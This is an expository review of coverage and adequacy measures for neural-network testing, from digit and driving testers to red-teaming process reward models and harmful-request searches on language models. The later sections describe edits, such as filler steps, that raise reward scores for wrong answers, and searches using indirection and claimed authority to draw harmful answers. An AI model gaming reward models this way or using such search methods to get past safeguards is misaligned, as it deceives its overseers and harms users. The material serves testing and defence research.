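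Three of the four researchers rated 630 images of digits, and all four rated 440 roads. In the table, agreement is the share of pilot inputs on which two assessors differed by at most one level. The last column is the correlation between the ratings and the chosen formula.

| Feature | What the formula measures | Agreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit: boldness | Number of light pixels | 100% | 0.67 |
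| Digit: discontinuity | Distance between successive sections of the digit | 100% | 0.90 |
| Digit: rotation | Slope of a line fitted through the digit | – | 0.43 |
| Digit: smoothness | Average angle of the curves | 66% | 0.05 |
| Road: smoothness | Smallest radius of curvature | 95.8% | 0.58 |
| Road: complexity | Number of turns | 87.5% | 0.63 |
| Road: range of directions | Number of 10° sectors the road points in | 89.5% | 0.66 |

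Rotation has no agreement figure because the assessors added it at their meeting. The researchers dropped digit smoothness because people found it hard to judge and no formula captured it. So the procedure can rule out a feature, whereas counting neurons involves no comparable check.

Even so, the surviving cells are only roughly readable. With a correlation of 0.43, many digits in a "leaning left" cell may not look left-leaning to a person. The assessors were also the tool's developers, so outsiders might have noticed different properties. And the procedure checks whether a formula matches what people see, but not whether the network's failures depend on it.

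For driving, Zohdinasab and colleagues added two features of the car's behaviour: how much its steering angle varies and its average distance from the lane centre. They took these from earlier work on measuring driving quality and did not put them through the rating procedure.

### What DeepHyperion found

The digit classifier was a standard network with 99.8% accuracy on ordinary test images. DeepHyperion alters digits much as it alters roads, by moving the points that control their curves, so the results still look like handwriting. The score for each digit is the network's confidence in the right answer minus its highest confidence in any wrong answer, so a negative score means the network misclassified the digit. Every search started from images of the digit 5. The driving network had learned to steer by copying the simulator's autopilot on 30 random roads.

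Zohdinasab and colleagues compared DeepHyperion with two other tools. DeepJanus looks for pairs of similar inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one that it does not, and rewards variety among the inputs it finds. DLFuzz alters pixels, guided by neuron coverage, and could only be applied to the digits. Each tool had 30 runs of one hour each on the digits and 10 runs of ten hours each on driving. The researchers then placed every tool's tests on the same two-feature grids, with up to 25 levels per feature.

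The researchers counted filled cells and failing cells separately, and DeepHyperion had significantly more of both than the other tools for every pair of features. On the digits, it found failures in more than 100 cells for each pair. With rotation and boldness, it filled over 250 more cells than the next-best tool and found failures in over 250 more. On driving, it did best with the two behavioural features. An average run filled 111.8 cells and found failures in 53.4, whereas DeepJanus found failures in about five. On a full grid of 625 cells, that would be about 18% filled and 9% failing. The researchers report counts rather than percentages. Counts suit their claim that DeepHyperion explores more widely than other tools, but they do not show that it has explored enough.

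Unsurprisingly, DeepHyperion filled more cells than its rivals, since neither of them was designed to fill cells. The total number of failures is better evidence because it does not depend on the grid used for the comparison. On driving, DeepHyperion found between 140 and 213 failures per run, depending on the features, and DeepJanus found about 5. On the digits, DeepHyperion found between 1,163 and 7,292, against 43 for DeepJanus and 111 for DLFuzz. The gap is partly because DeepJanus is designed to trace the boundary between success and failure, not to collect as many failures as possible. Still, DeepHyperion did not find fewer failures as a result of spreading its search across cells.

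It is harder to tell how many of these failures were really different, because one fault can cause failures in many neighbouring cells. Zohdinasab and colleagues therefore measured how spread out the failing cells were. For each failing cell, they took the distance to the farthest other failing cell, and they averaged these distances. DeepHyperion's failures were significantly more spread out in every comparison on the digits and for four of the five pairs of driving features. But this measure is sensitive to outliers. If fifty failing cells sit together and one lies far away, the measure uses the distance to the distant cell for all fifty.

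The researchers also looked for regions where failure was likely. They flagged a cell if the share of all the tests generated there that failed was above 0.8 and the lower end of its confidence interval was above 0.65. With the usual 95% interval, a cell where every test failed would need at least eight tests to be flagged. The flagged cells on the digits are easy to understand. The network often misread thin digits that leaned left, and it had trouble with bold 5s in which part of the stroke closed into a loop, since these can pass for a 6 or a 9. Supporters hope an archive will provide this kind of explanation, which a neuron coverage report cannot give.

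The driving results are less convincing. Two of the three driving maps have a clear region of likely failure, and both use the car's average distance from the lane centre as a feature. The tool defines failure by the car's greatest distance from the lane centre, so cells with a high average are bound to contain many failures. These regions are therefore partly a result of how failure is defined. The third map uses the number of turns and the sharpest bend, which a tester can know before running any test, and it has no such region. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that behavioural features may describe the conditions for failure better. If so, the more informative cells are also harder to target, because a tester cannot choose how the car will behave.

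### Varied images and distinct faults

DeepHyperion's developers counted failures and cells, but not faults. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, tested the link to faults for a related idea, that more varied test sets find more of them. They used no archive. They passed each image through a separate network, trained on millions of labelled photographs, which turns an image into a list of numbers describing its shapes and colours. If the rows of a matrix $V$ hold these lists for a test set $S$, the set's *geometric diversity* is

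$$G(S) = \det(VV^{T})$$

This is the squared volume of the shape the rows span. Suppose each image had only two features. Images at (1, 0) and (0, 1) would score 1, images at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.36, and two identical images would score 0.

A neural network has no faulty line of code, so the researchers had to estimate faults. They collected all the images that a network got wrong and grouped them by their features, their correct label and the label the network gave. Each group counted as one fault, which gave between 85 and 187 faults per network. To check the groups, they retrained two networks, each on most of the images in one group at a time. On average, the retrained networks got 67% and 69% of the remaining images in that group right, but only 28% and 30% of the images in other groups. The groups therefore seem to reflect partly separate weaknesses.

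The main experiment covered six combinations of network and dataset and five sizes of test set, from 100 to 1,000 images. For each of the 30 settings, the researchers drew 60 random test sets and correlated the diversity of each set with the number of faults it revealed. They also correlated the number of faults with seven coverage measures and with a simpler diversity measure based on the standard deviation of each feature.

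| Measure | Significant positive correlations with faults, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of features | 10 |
| k-multisection neuron coverage | 5 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood version | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, distance version | 0 |

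Geometric diversity was the only measure consistently correlated with faults, and the correlation was modest, ranging from 0.26 to 0.39 for the two networks that read handwritten digits. The seven coverage measures together had 18 significant positive results out of 210. Surprise coverage did poorly here on ordinary images alone, although it had done comparatively well when Chen, Yan and colleagues mixed attack inputs with ordinary ones. Diversity correlated with faults only when many similar errors were counted as one fault. In preliminary experiments, Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no significant correlation between diversity and the share of images that a network got wrong.

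The main result could be circular, because the same image features went into both the diversity score and the fault groups. A varied set of images might reach more groups of any kind, including groups of errors. To check this, Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped *all* the test images, both those the network got right and those it got wrong, and counted how many of these groups each test set reached. In eight comparisons on two networks, this count never had a significant positive correlation with the number of faults (the correlations ranged from −0.27 to 0.17). They concluded that circularity did not explain their main result.

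This check may be the most important part of the study for archive coverage, because counting how many general groups a test set reaches is much closer to counting filled cells than calculating a volume is. The count did not predict faults. The groups were irregular clusters found by an algorithm, so a well-chosen grid might do better. Still, the study supports the idea that varied tests reveal more faults, but not the practice of measuring variety by counting regions.

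Geometric diversity could not replace archive coverage as an adequacy criterion. It has no fixed maximum, so it cannot show how much testing remains or when to stop. Adding a test can also lower it, and adding a duplicate image reduces it to zero, which is why the researchers removed duplicates first. It can still help testers choose between two test sets of the same size.

### Grids that a network learns

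Other researchers have kept the grid but learned the features with a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks trained together. One compresses an image into a few numbers, and the other rebuilds the image from them. These numbers, called latent features, serve as coordinates on a *manifold*, a small region of the space of all possible images where realistic ones lie. Dividing each of $d$ coordinates into $k$ levels gives $k^d$ cells, and *manifold combination coverage* is visited-cell coverage on this grid. Unlike an archive, this measure does not favour severe tests over mild ones.

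Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, checked whether such cells follow the content of images. They used eight coordinates with three levels each, which gave 6,561 cells, and measured the coverage of 28,000 images of each digit separately. Single digits covered 14% to 30% of the cells, and all ten together covered 83.6%. Neuron coverage was 73.3% to 73.5% in every case, so this measure could not distinguish a test set containing only 1s from one containing all ten digits. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between the cell an image fell in and the digit it showed was 0.83, compared with 0.13 for neurons.

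This is good evidence that cells can stand for kinds of input, but Byun and Rayadurgam did not test whether cell coverage predicts faults. They also point out that nobody controls which features the network learns. A coordinate may correspond to the thickness of a digit, or to nothing a person could name. In that case, the tester has to look at generated examples to see what kind of input would fill an empty cell.

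Byun and colleagues later tested whether filling such cells helps to find failures. They used nine networks: three that read digits, three that classify photographs and three that steer a car. For each task they collected a large pool of labelled tests. They went through the pool in random order, kept each test that reached a new cell, and capped the number of tests. This in effect built an archive that kept the first test in each cell instead of the worst. They compared the archived tests with randomly chosen ones. The table gives the share of tests that revealed a failure in networks of one design, ResNet-32, for grids with seven coordinates.

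| Task | Random tests | Five levels per coordinate | Six levels per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.110 | 0.077 | 0.076 |
| Photographs of objects | 0.112 | 0.113 | 0.116 |
| Steering a car | 0.171 | 0.309 | 0.400 |

The other network designs showed much the same pattern. Choosing tests to fill cells raised the failure rate on steering to between about two and nearly four times its previous level, made little difference on photographs, and lowered the rate by about a third on digits. Byun and colleagues link the steering result to the pool of tests, which were recorded in different circumstances from the training images. Coverage favours inputs that differ from those already chosen, so it helps more when the pool contains many scenes unlike those in training. Filling cells might therefore be more useful for testing how a car will cope in a new town than for rechecking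 familiar conditions.

Two details limit what this experiment shows about high coverage. The grids had 78,125 and 279,936 cells, and a test set could hold at most 10,000 tests, so coverage never exceeded 13% on the coarser grid or 4% on the finer one. The results therefore concern the early stages of filling a grid, not the difference between 70% and 80% coverage. The experiment also counted failures, and several failures may share a cause.

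Byun and colleagues found more failures with a much simpler method. They ranked the tests by how uncertain the network was about each one and took those at the top. On the same three networks, this raised the share of failures to 0.409, 0.433 and 0.557, and adding a coverage requirement generally lowered it. Requiring coverage may be counterproductive if the only aim is to find failures. But ranking cannot measure how much of the input space a test set has reached, which is the purpose of a coverage measure.

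### Counting combinations of learned features

The number of cells grows quickly as features are added. In *Input Distribution Coverage*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) deal with this by borrowing a technique from ordinary software testing, which is to cover combinations of a few features at a time. Suppose there are five features with ten levels each. A full grid has 100,000 cells. There are ten ways to choose two of the five features, and each pair has 100 combinations of levels, so covering every pair means meeting 1,000 requirements. A single test meets ten of them. This approach has two drawbacks. Because each test meets several requirements instead of filling one cell, a high coverage percentage can come from far fewer tests. A set of tests that covers every pair could also miss a failure that needs three particular features together.

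Dola and colleagues illustrate learned features with simple shapes drawn on a grid of 4,096 pixels. Five of the autoencoder's six learned coordinates matched horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape. The sixth did not change with the image, so the method could ignore it. These shapes are an easy case because their makers generated them from exactly those five properties. For ordinary datasets, there is no established way to work out which features the network has learned.

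Their method also offers an answer to the problem of cells that stay empty because no valid test belongs there. It first discards tests that do not resemble the training data, so distorted images cannot raise coverage. It then uses the fact that the training process pushes the coordinates towards independent standard normal distributions. For $k$ such coordinates, the squared distance from the origin,

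$$z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_k^2,$$

follows a known distribution, the chi-squared distribution with $k$ degrees of freedom. The tester sets a probability below which inputs count as infeasible, and the method removes combinations that fall outside the limit from the denominator. This gives a principled version of the fraction that Mouret and Clune wanted but could not calculate. The weakness is that the training data decide what counts as feasible. If a network has never seen a flooded road, the method may exclude flooded roads from the coverage figure, although they are an obvious thing to test.

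Dola and colleagues report a positive correlation between their coverage measure and the number of fault-revealing inputs in a test set. That supports the favourable view more directly than the association between cells and digits does. But they count inputs, so a hundred misread images with the same cause count a hundred times. Aghababaeyan and colleagues reject this way of counting as misleading, and their results changed when they switched to counting estimated faults.

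### Where researchers claim adequacy

Dola and colleagues call their measure a test adequacy criterion. Dola's later thesis, *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, describes a generator whose tests reach "100% test adequacy", which means only that the tests meet every requirement the criterion sets. For DeepHyperion, Zohdinasab and colleagues present filled cells as a measure of how widely a tool explores. They do not claim that filled cells show adequacy, or name a level that would be enough.

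Some recent work on red teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to expose its weaknesses, is similarly cautious. Shihab and Afrin do not treat a high share of filled cells alone as proof that testing was sufficient. Neither do Donaghy and Rastogi, whose experiment with competing programs is closely related to red teaming.

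## The conditional view, that coverage guarantees a little under stated assumptions

Shihab and Afrin ask what the percentage of filled cells can guarantee, and under what assumptions. They study process reward models, which score each step of a language model's reasoning instead of only its final answer. Developers use the scores to choose between candidate solutions and, as *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes, to train the language models that write them.

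A language model trained on such scores may learn to write whatever scores well, even if it is wrong. Shihab and Afrin therefore search for edits that make a correct solution wrong but raise its score. Each such edit counts as a failure of the reward model, and its severity is the rise in the score. On the scale of 0 to 1, an edit that changes the final answer from the correct 42 to 45 and raises the score from 0.70 to 0.85 has a severity of 0.15. The severity is 0 if the score does not rise or the answer stays right.

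### Visited, failing and repaired cells

The true severity $g(c)$ of a cell $c$ is the highest severity of any test that belongs in it, including tests that nobody has run. A guarantee requires an upper bound on $g(c)$, and neither visiting a cell nor finding a failure in it provides one.

Shihab and Afrin therefore add a third kind of coverage. After a search, they *repair* the reward model by training it to give the archived edits lower scores. A cell then counts as repaired only if there is a valid upper bound on $g(c)$ for the retrained model, and *repaired-cell coverage* is the share of cells that are repaired. Training on a cell's elite does not establish this bound, since other edits in the same cell may still work. A fresh search that finds nothing does not establish it either, although Shihab and Afrin use one as an informal approximation.

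In the driving archive, the elite for moderate bends in moderate traffic has a severity of 0.9. That cell is visited but not failing. To count it towards repaired-cell coverage, the tester would have to prove that no scenario in that cell exceeds a stated severity, such as 0.95. The archive provides no such proof for any of its 20 visited cells.

The results do not depend on the repair. They would also apply to an unmodified system if someone could prove upper bounds for its cells.

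### What a share of cells can limit

Suppose the repaired cells make up a share $\rho$ of the grid and none of them has a severity above $\varepsilon$. Let $U$ be the highest severity among the other cells before the repair, and let $\zeta$ be the most by which retraining raised any of them. Training a network to remove one weakness can make another worse, so Shihab and Afrin do not assume that $\zeta$ is zero. Their *finite-cell theorem* limits the average severity over all $M$ cells after the repair:

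$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{c} g(c) \;\leq\; \rho\,\varepsilon + (1-\rho)(U+\zeta)$$

It also limits the share of cells with severity above $\varepsilon$ to $1-\rho$. The proof sums the cells' upper bounds, which are $\varepsilon$ for each repaired cell and $U+\zeta$ for each of the others.

For example, suppose a tester has proved that 20 of 25 cells have a severity of at most 0.05, and knows only that severity in the other five cannot exceed 1. The average is then at most 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.24, and at most five cells are worse than 0.05. Proving the same bound for four more cells would lower the limit on the average to 0.088, so more coverage gives a stronger guarantee here.

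This average treats every cell as equally important. Shihab and Afrin also give a version that weights each cell, for example by its share of real use. If the five unproven cells in the example account for half of all use, the limit rises from 0.24 to 0.525, although coverage is still 80%.

The theorem is little more than bookkeeping, and nearly all the difficulty is in obtaining the upper bounds. Without them, a tester cannot substitute visited-cell coverage for $\rho$, because an archive could have every cell visited and still have $\rho = 0$.

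### Why the worst cell can escape

Shihab and Afrin prove that the percentage of cells repaired cannot by itself guarantee any reduction in the worst-case severity. Suppose all the cells in a grid have a severity of 0.9, and a perfect repair reduces all but one of them to zero. The worst severity is still 0.9. The same construction works for any grid with at least two cells and any coverage below 100%.

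High coverage would be stronger evidence about the worst case if a tester could show that the search reaches the most dangerous cells first. Arguably, real cells differ in how dangerous they are and a good search should do this, but the tester would need separate evidence that it does, because the coverage percentage doesn't show it.

Shihab and Afrin illustrate the problem with an artificial 24 × 24 grid of 576 cells with known severities. A few smooth peaks made some regions severe, but most of the grid was mild. They scaled the severities so that the worst cell had a value of 1, ran MAP-Elites with increasing budgets, and reset the severity of every cell it had reached to 0.017. The last column of the table gives the tempting estimate, which is the share of cells left uncovered plus 0.017.

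| Tests run | Cells covered | Worst severity left | Tempting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.000 | 0.727 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.954 | 0.467 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.954 | 0.197 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.616 | 0.057 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.149 | 0.019 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.017 | 0.017 |

The worst remaining severity did not change between 55% and 82% coverage. At 96%, about 23 cells remained unfilled, and one still had a severity of 0.616, about eleven times the tempting estimate. The finite-cell theorem limits the average to about 0.041 at the same coverage. Both figures are correct, but a tester worried about a single catastrophic failure needs the worst-case figure of 0.616.

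This grid was also more favorable to coverage than a real one would be. Each cell had a single severity, so one visit revealed everything about it, and the repair always worked. The grid tests the theorem's arithmetic but cannot show how severity is spread across a real system's cells.

### Measuring distance instead of counting cells

To limit the worst case, a tester has to know how far an untested case can be from a tested one, and how much severity can change over that distance. Let $B$ be a set of tests whose severities are all at most $\varepsilon$. For every possible test, take the distance to the nearest member of $B$. The largest of these distances is the *covering radius*, $r$. Severity is *$L$-Lipschitz* if the severities of any two tests differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them, so $L$ is a limit on how steeply severity can change. Shihab and Afrin's *metric-cover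 theorem* then gives

$$\text{worst severity} \;\leq\; \varepsilon + L\,r$$

The guarantee holds because any untested case is within $r$ of some test in $B$, that test has severity at most $\varepsilon$, and severity can rise by at most $Lr$ over that distance.

Suppose the bends that the driving agent meets range from 0 to 10 in sharpness, and that sharpness alone determines severity. A tester runs five tests, at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the highest severity is 0.6. Every bend is within 1 of a test, so $r = 1$. If $L = 0.2$, the severity on any bend is at most 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, and the agent never leaves its lane. If $L = 0.5$, the limit is 1.1, which does not rule out a failure. If the five tests were instead at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the sharpest bend would be 5 away from the nearest test, and the limit would be 1.6 even with $L = 0.2$ and the same highest severity.

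The theorem also shows what a full archive guarantees. If the same range is divided into five cells, each 2 wide, and every cell holds a test, then every possible road shares a cell with a tested one. So $r$ is at most 2 and the limit is 1.0, just enough to rule out a failure. If the sharpest cell is empty and the nearest test is at 6, coverage falls only to 80%, but $r$ doubles to 4 and the limit rises to 1.4. An empty cell at the edge of the grid can raise the limit much more than one surrounded by tests, even though both reduce coverage by the same amount.

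MAP-Elites discards any test that is milder than the elite in its cell, even though this theorem could use that test as evidence that one more point in the space is no worse than $\varepsilon$. A tester who logged every test could reduce $r$ without raising $\varepsilon$.

*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) took a similar approach earlier, using a finite grid of points and a Lipschitz assumption to obtain guarantees about the inputs between the points. Testers of robots and aircraft call the covering radius *dispersion*. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) report in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that dispersion is hard to compute in many dimensions and can be overly conservative. They describe a substitute that averages the gaps across a grid of points. It is easier to compute,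 but an average can hide one large gap, so the substitute cannot limit the worst case either.

### Two reward models with very different archives

Shihab and Afrin then attacked real reward models, using correct solutions to school mathematics problems. Their grid had five kinds of edit. Two added confident or formal wording around a wrong answer, one inserted needless checking steps, one repeated the wrong answer, and one replaced the final number. The search scored 45 edited versions of each of 107 solutions.

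A reward model gives one score per step. Shihab and Afrin tried combining these scores by taking the average and by taking the minimum. The cell counts and severities in the table are for the average.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | RLHFlow-Llama3.1-PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Failing cells, out of 25 | 10 | 25 |
| Highest severity | 0.294 | 0.005 |
| Failing edits, average score | 44 | 645 |
| Failing edits, minimum score | 1 | 675 |

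The RLHFlow model looks far worse than the Qwen model by failing-cell coverage, at 100% against 40%. But its worst failure raised the score by 0.005, less than a fiftieth of the largest rise for Qwen. The comparison depends on what counts as a failure, because Shihab and Afrin counted any rise at all, and a threshold of 0.01 would have left no failing cells in the RLHFlow archive. That threshold would have mattered less for Qwen, where the share of problems with at least one failing edit fell from 16.8% with no threshold to 15.0% at 0.01 and 3.7% at 0.1.

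Most of the Qwen failures had a simple cause. If a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar r$, adding $m$ steps with an average of $\bar u$ changes the overall average by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}(\bar u - \bar r)$$

Adding four steps that average 0.9 to four steps that average 0.7 raises the overall average by 0.1, even if the new steps only pad out a wrong answer. Adding steps can never raise the minimum, which is why scoring by the minimum blocked nearly all these attacks on the Qwen model.

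Shihab and Afrin checked this explanation with five simpler edits, all of which also changed the final number. All 47 failures came from the two edits that added empty filler, and none came from the three that altered a calculation or dropped a step. Edits from several rows of the original grid also add text, so its ten failing cells may largely reflect one weakness.

A different problem arose with another model, Skywork-o1. The software could not read the model's scores and recorded every change as zero, so the archive had no failing cells. A careless tester could have concluded that the model was robust. Shihab and Afrin excluded the run. Visited-cell coverage is meaningful only if someone has checked that the severity measurement works.

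### Whether the archive was needed

With the same budget of 45 edits per solution, random edits and a systematic pass through the grid each found failures in 48% of the cells on the Qwen model, compared with 40% for MAP-Elites. A search that pursued only the most severe edit reached 12%. In a second comparison on 54 problems, random edits tied with MAP-Elites at 40%, and only the systematic pass reached 48%. These results are unsurprising, because the tester can choose which of the 25 cells to fill and 45 edits are enough to try them all. They are weak evidence about a system such as the driving agent, where the tester cannot choose the cell in advance.

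The archive had no special value for repair either. Shihab and Afrin split the problems in two, found 20 failing edits on one half, retrained the Qwen model on them, and ran a new attack on the other half. The number of problems in that second half with a failing edit fell from 8 of 54 to between 2 and 4, depending on the random seed. The highest severity fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, so the worst attack after the repair was still more than half as severe as the worst one before it.

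Retraining on failures from random edits, the systematic pass or the severity-only search left 2 of 54 problems vulnerable in each case. These repairs worked at least as well as the one that used the archive, and they used no more attacks. Retraining on ordinary solutions alone changed nothing. Shihab and Afrin conclude that the improvement came from training on attacks of any origin, and they claim only that the archive is useful for organising an audit.

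They had already tried a simpler repair. A new search afterwards found one failing edit on the full set of problems, down from 44, and none on a harder set of mathematics problems, down from 41. These results are encouraging, but no cell has been repaired in the sense the theorems require.

### Diagnostics, not certificates

Shihab and Afrin put numbers from the Qwen archive into the metric-cover formula. They set the distance between two cells to 1 if the kinds of edit differ, plus a quarter for each step in size. The steepest change they observed gave $L = 0.46$, and they assumed that a repair would bring every audited cell down to $\varepsilon = 0.02$.

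Auditing the five most severe cells (20% of the grid) left $r = 1$, because at least one kind of edit had no audited cell. The formula then gives a limit of 0.02 + 0.46 × 1 = 0.48, which is higher than the worst failure seen before any repair. Auditing the top 20 cells (80%) gave the same $r$ and the same limit. The value of $r$ fell to 0, and the limit to 0.02, only when the audit covered all 25 cells. By the same arithmetic, auditing just five cells, the middle size of each kind of edit, would have given $r = 0.5$ and a limit of 0.25.

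They call these figures diagnostics and warn against reading them as guarantees. The severities came from a search, so the true ones may be higher. The steepest observed change is likewise only a lower bound on $L$. For the finite-cell theorem, they used failing-cell coverage in place of repaired-cell coverage, without a limit on the harm that retraining might do elsewhere. Their distance compares cells, but the theorem needs distances between complete attacks, including the problem and the exact wording. When $r$ is 0 over the 25 cells, each combination of kind and size has been tried, but almost every possible wording remains untested.

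Strictly speaking, the real model's repaired-cell coverage is zero because no cell has a proven upper bound. The finite-cell theorem then guarantees only that the average severity is at most 1, which is true of every reward model.

### How hard the assumptions are to check

Sampling cannot establish $L$, since the steepest change may lie between points that nobody compared. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) illustrates this problem for CLEVER, the robustness score that Dong and colleagues had compared with neuron coverage. Its example is a staircase-shaped function, with flat steps joined by very narrow, very steep ramps. Random samples nearly always land on the flat steps, so an estimate based on them is the same as it would be for a constant function.

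Calculating $L$ exactly from the network itself is NP-hard even for networks with two layers, as *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proved, so no known method is fast on every network. For three layers, even approximating $L$ to within any fixed factor is NP-hard, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025). Multiplying the limits for the separate layers gives a quick upper bound, but *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization* (2020) calls it loose and overly pessimistic.

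For transformers, the networks behind most language models, the bound can be extremely loose. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers while limiting $L$. With $L$ below 10, a model reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model's accuracy, they had to let the proven limit on $L$ rise to $10^{264}$. The true value is probably far lower, since the network's internal numbers stayed small. But a guarantee has to use the proven limit, and no set of tests could make $r$ small enough to compensate.

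Standard transformers have no finite $L$ over all possible numerical inputs, and *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes that controlling $L$ usually requires a modified design. Texts of limited length are finite in number, so a finite $L$ always exists for them, but if one minimal edit can raise severity from 0 to 1, the theorem gives a limit below 1 only after somebody has tested every text.

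Process reward models do react to edits that change little of substance. In earlier work, *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) inserted redundant steps that left the final answer unchanged, and the same Qwen model then scored 47.6% of solutions more than a tenth higher. Whether this makes $L$ large depends on how one measures distance, because the padded solution is very close to the original in meaning but not in length. Text has no standard distance measure, and *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) describes a workable and meaningful notion of neighbourhood as an open problem.

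Kezins and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by proving a bound for each region directly, which is what repaired-cell coverage requires. They studied classifiers that flag harmful text. Each classifier turns a text into a list of numbers, and its last stage computes a harm score from a weighted sum of them. The researchers drew boxes around the lists for 10,000 harmful texts and calculated the lowest harm score anywhere in each box. They could do this quickly and exactly by setting each number to whichever end of its range in the box lowers the sum.

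For all three classifiers and every arrangement of boxes, some point inside a box would have passed as harmless. This shows that an exact calculation can still fail to give a useful upper bound. It does not prove that the classifiers have usable weaknesses, because such a point may not correspond to any text a person could write. The boxes also missed many real cases. For the largest classifier, a single box contained only 23% of the harmful texts held back for checking, so even a successful proof would not have covered most of them.

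Physical systems have more natural distances, but their behaviour can change abruptly. In *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, Aguilar Martín (2026) studied programs that predict how a simulated cart will move. A tester accepts a program if its predictions match the simulator on a set of random runs. These runs seldom reach a wall at one end of the track, so a program that omits the wall can pass. A planner that relies on that program then drives the cart into the wall.

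If the prediction and the true motion were both $L$-Lipschitz, a large error could not be confined to a tiny region. An error of size $\eta$ at one point would exceed the tester's tolerance $\varepsilon$ everywhere within a distance of $(\eta-\varepsilon)/2L$, and any test in that area would reveal it. But the wall stops the cart instantly, so no finite $L$ applies. The driving agent could have the same problem. Its distance from the lane centre may grow smoothly as bends sharpen, until on a slightly sharper bend it clips a barrier and spins.

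Aguilar Martín obtained a guarantee for the cart by dividing its possible states into regions. If both the program and the simulator had an $L$ of at most 5.77, the random runs would have caught an error as large as the one at the wall. The guarantee held only for the part of the space that those runs explored well, and the planner that drove into the wall made about 98% of its queries outside that part.

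## Whether fuller archives find more failures

Proven limits on severity are rare, so the case for archive coverage rests mostly on experiments. Sceptics predict that searches that fill more cells do not reliably find more faults, even with the same number of test runs. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) provides some relevant counts from using MAP-Elites to look for requests that draw harmful answers from language models.

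### One grid, three models

The study sorted requests into a grid of 625 cells, with 25 levels for how indirect the request was and 25 for how much authority the sender claimed. Two other language models rated each answer from 0 to 1 for ten kinds of harm. The highest rating was the answer's severity, and a severity above 0.5 counted as a failure. Each search used 15,000 queries.

| | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
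|---|---|---|---|
| Filled cells | 394 (63.04%) | 227 (36.32%) | 452 (72.32%) |
| Failing cells | 370 | 146 | 0 |
| Mean severity of elites | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Highest severity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| QD-score | 366.9 | 165.8 | 213.2 |

The model with the fullest archive had no failing cells. This comparison, like the one in Dong and colleagues' study of neuron coverage, varies the system rather than the tests, so it does not count against coverage as a measure of testing. It does show that the percentage of cells filled does not measure how dangerous a model is. The QD-score is misleading in the same way. GPT-5-Mini scored higher than GPT-OSS-20B because its 452 moderate severities add up to a larger total. Munshi and colleagues describe GPT-5-Mini's QD-score as the lowest of the three, but their table shows otherwise.

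The zero for GPT-5-Mini also depends on the threshold. Its elites had a mean severity of 0.472 and a maximum of 0.50. The mean could be that close to the maximum only if at least two-thirds of the filled cells reached 0.4. With a threshold just below 0.4, the model would have had at least 300 failing cells.

The coverage figures are also odd. A request's cell depends only on its wording, so random requests should fill about as many cells on one model as on another, but they filled 33 cells on Llama-3-8B and 5 on GPT-OSS-20B. A likely reason is the paper's "empty-cell quality threshold" of 0.05. If this means that a request can enter an empty cell only with a severity of at least 0.05, cells where the model behaved safely count as unvisited. Coverage would then partly measure how badly the model behaves, and the 64% of cells that stayed empty on GPT-OSS-20B might include many that the search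 reached.

### Five methods on the same model

Comparing methods on a single model is closer to what the sceptics' prediction requires. Munshi and colleagues gave the same budget to random requests and to three published search methods called GCG, TAP and PAIR. Converting their percentages into cells gives these counts:

| Method | Llama-3-8B: filled | Llama-3-8B: failing | GPT-OSS-20B: filled | GPT-OSS-20B: failing |
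|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33 | 30 | 5 | 3 |
| GCG | 45 | 173 | 217 | 0 |
| TAP | 261 | 255 | 160 | 68 |
| PAIR | 384 | 291 | 395 | 73 |
| MAP-Elites | 394 | 370 | 227 | 146 |

One entry is impossible, because GCG cannot have found 173 failing cells on Llama-3-8B if it filled only 45. The paper also gives the coverage of random requests on GPT-5-Mini as 9.01% in one table and 4.96% in another. Given these discrepancies, it would be unwise to read much into small differences between methods.

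Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree. If $d$ is the difference between a method's two ranks and $n$ is the number of methods, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

On Llama-3-8B, the five methods rank in the same order by filled cells and by failing cells, so $\rho = 1$. On GPT-OSS-20B, the squared differences in rank add up to 8, which gives $\rho = 0.6$. Of the 120 possible orders of five methods, 21 would give a correlation of 0.6 or more, so a correlation at least this high would occur by chance about one time in six. The perfect correlation on Llama-3-8B is also weaker evidence than it looks because it includes the impossible entry for GCG. On GPT-5-Mini, the correlation can't be calculated because no method found a failing cell.

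Choosing a method by coverage can mean finding fewer failing cells, most clearly on GPT-OSS-20B. There, PAIR filled 63.20% of the grid and found 73 failing cells, while MAP-Elites filled 36.32% and found 146.

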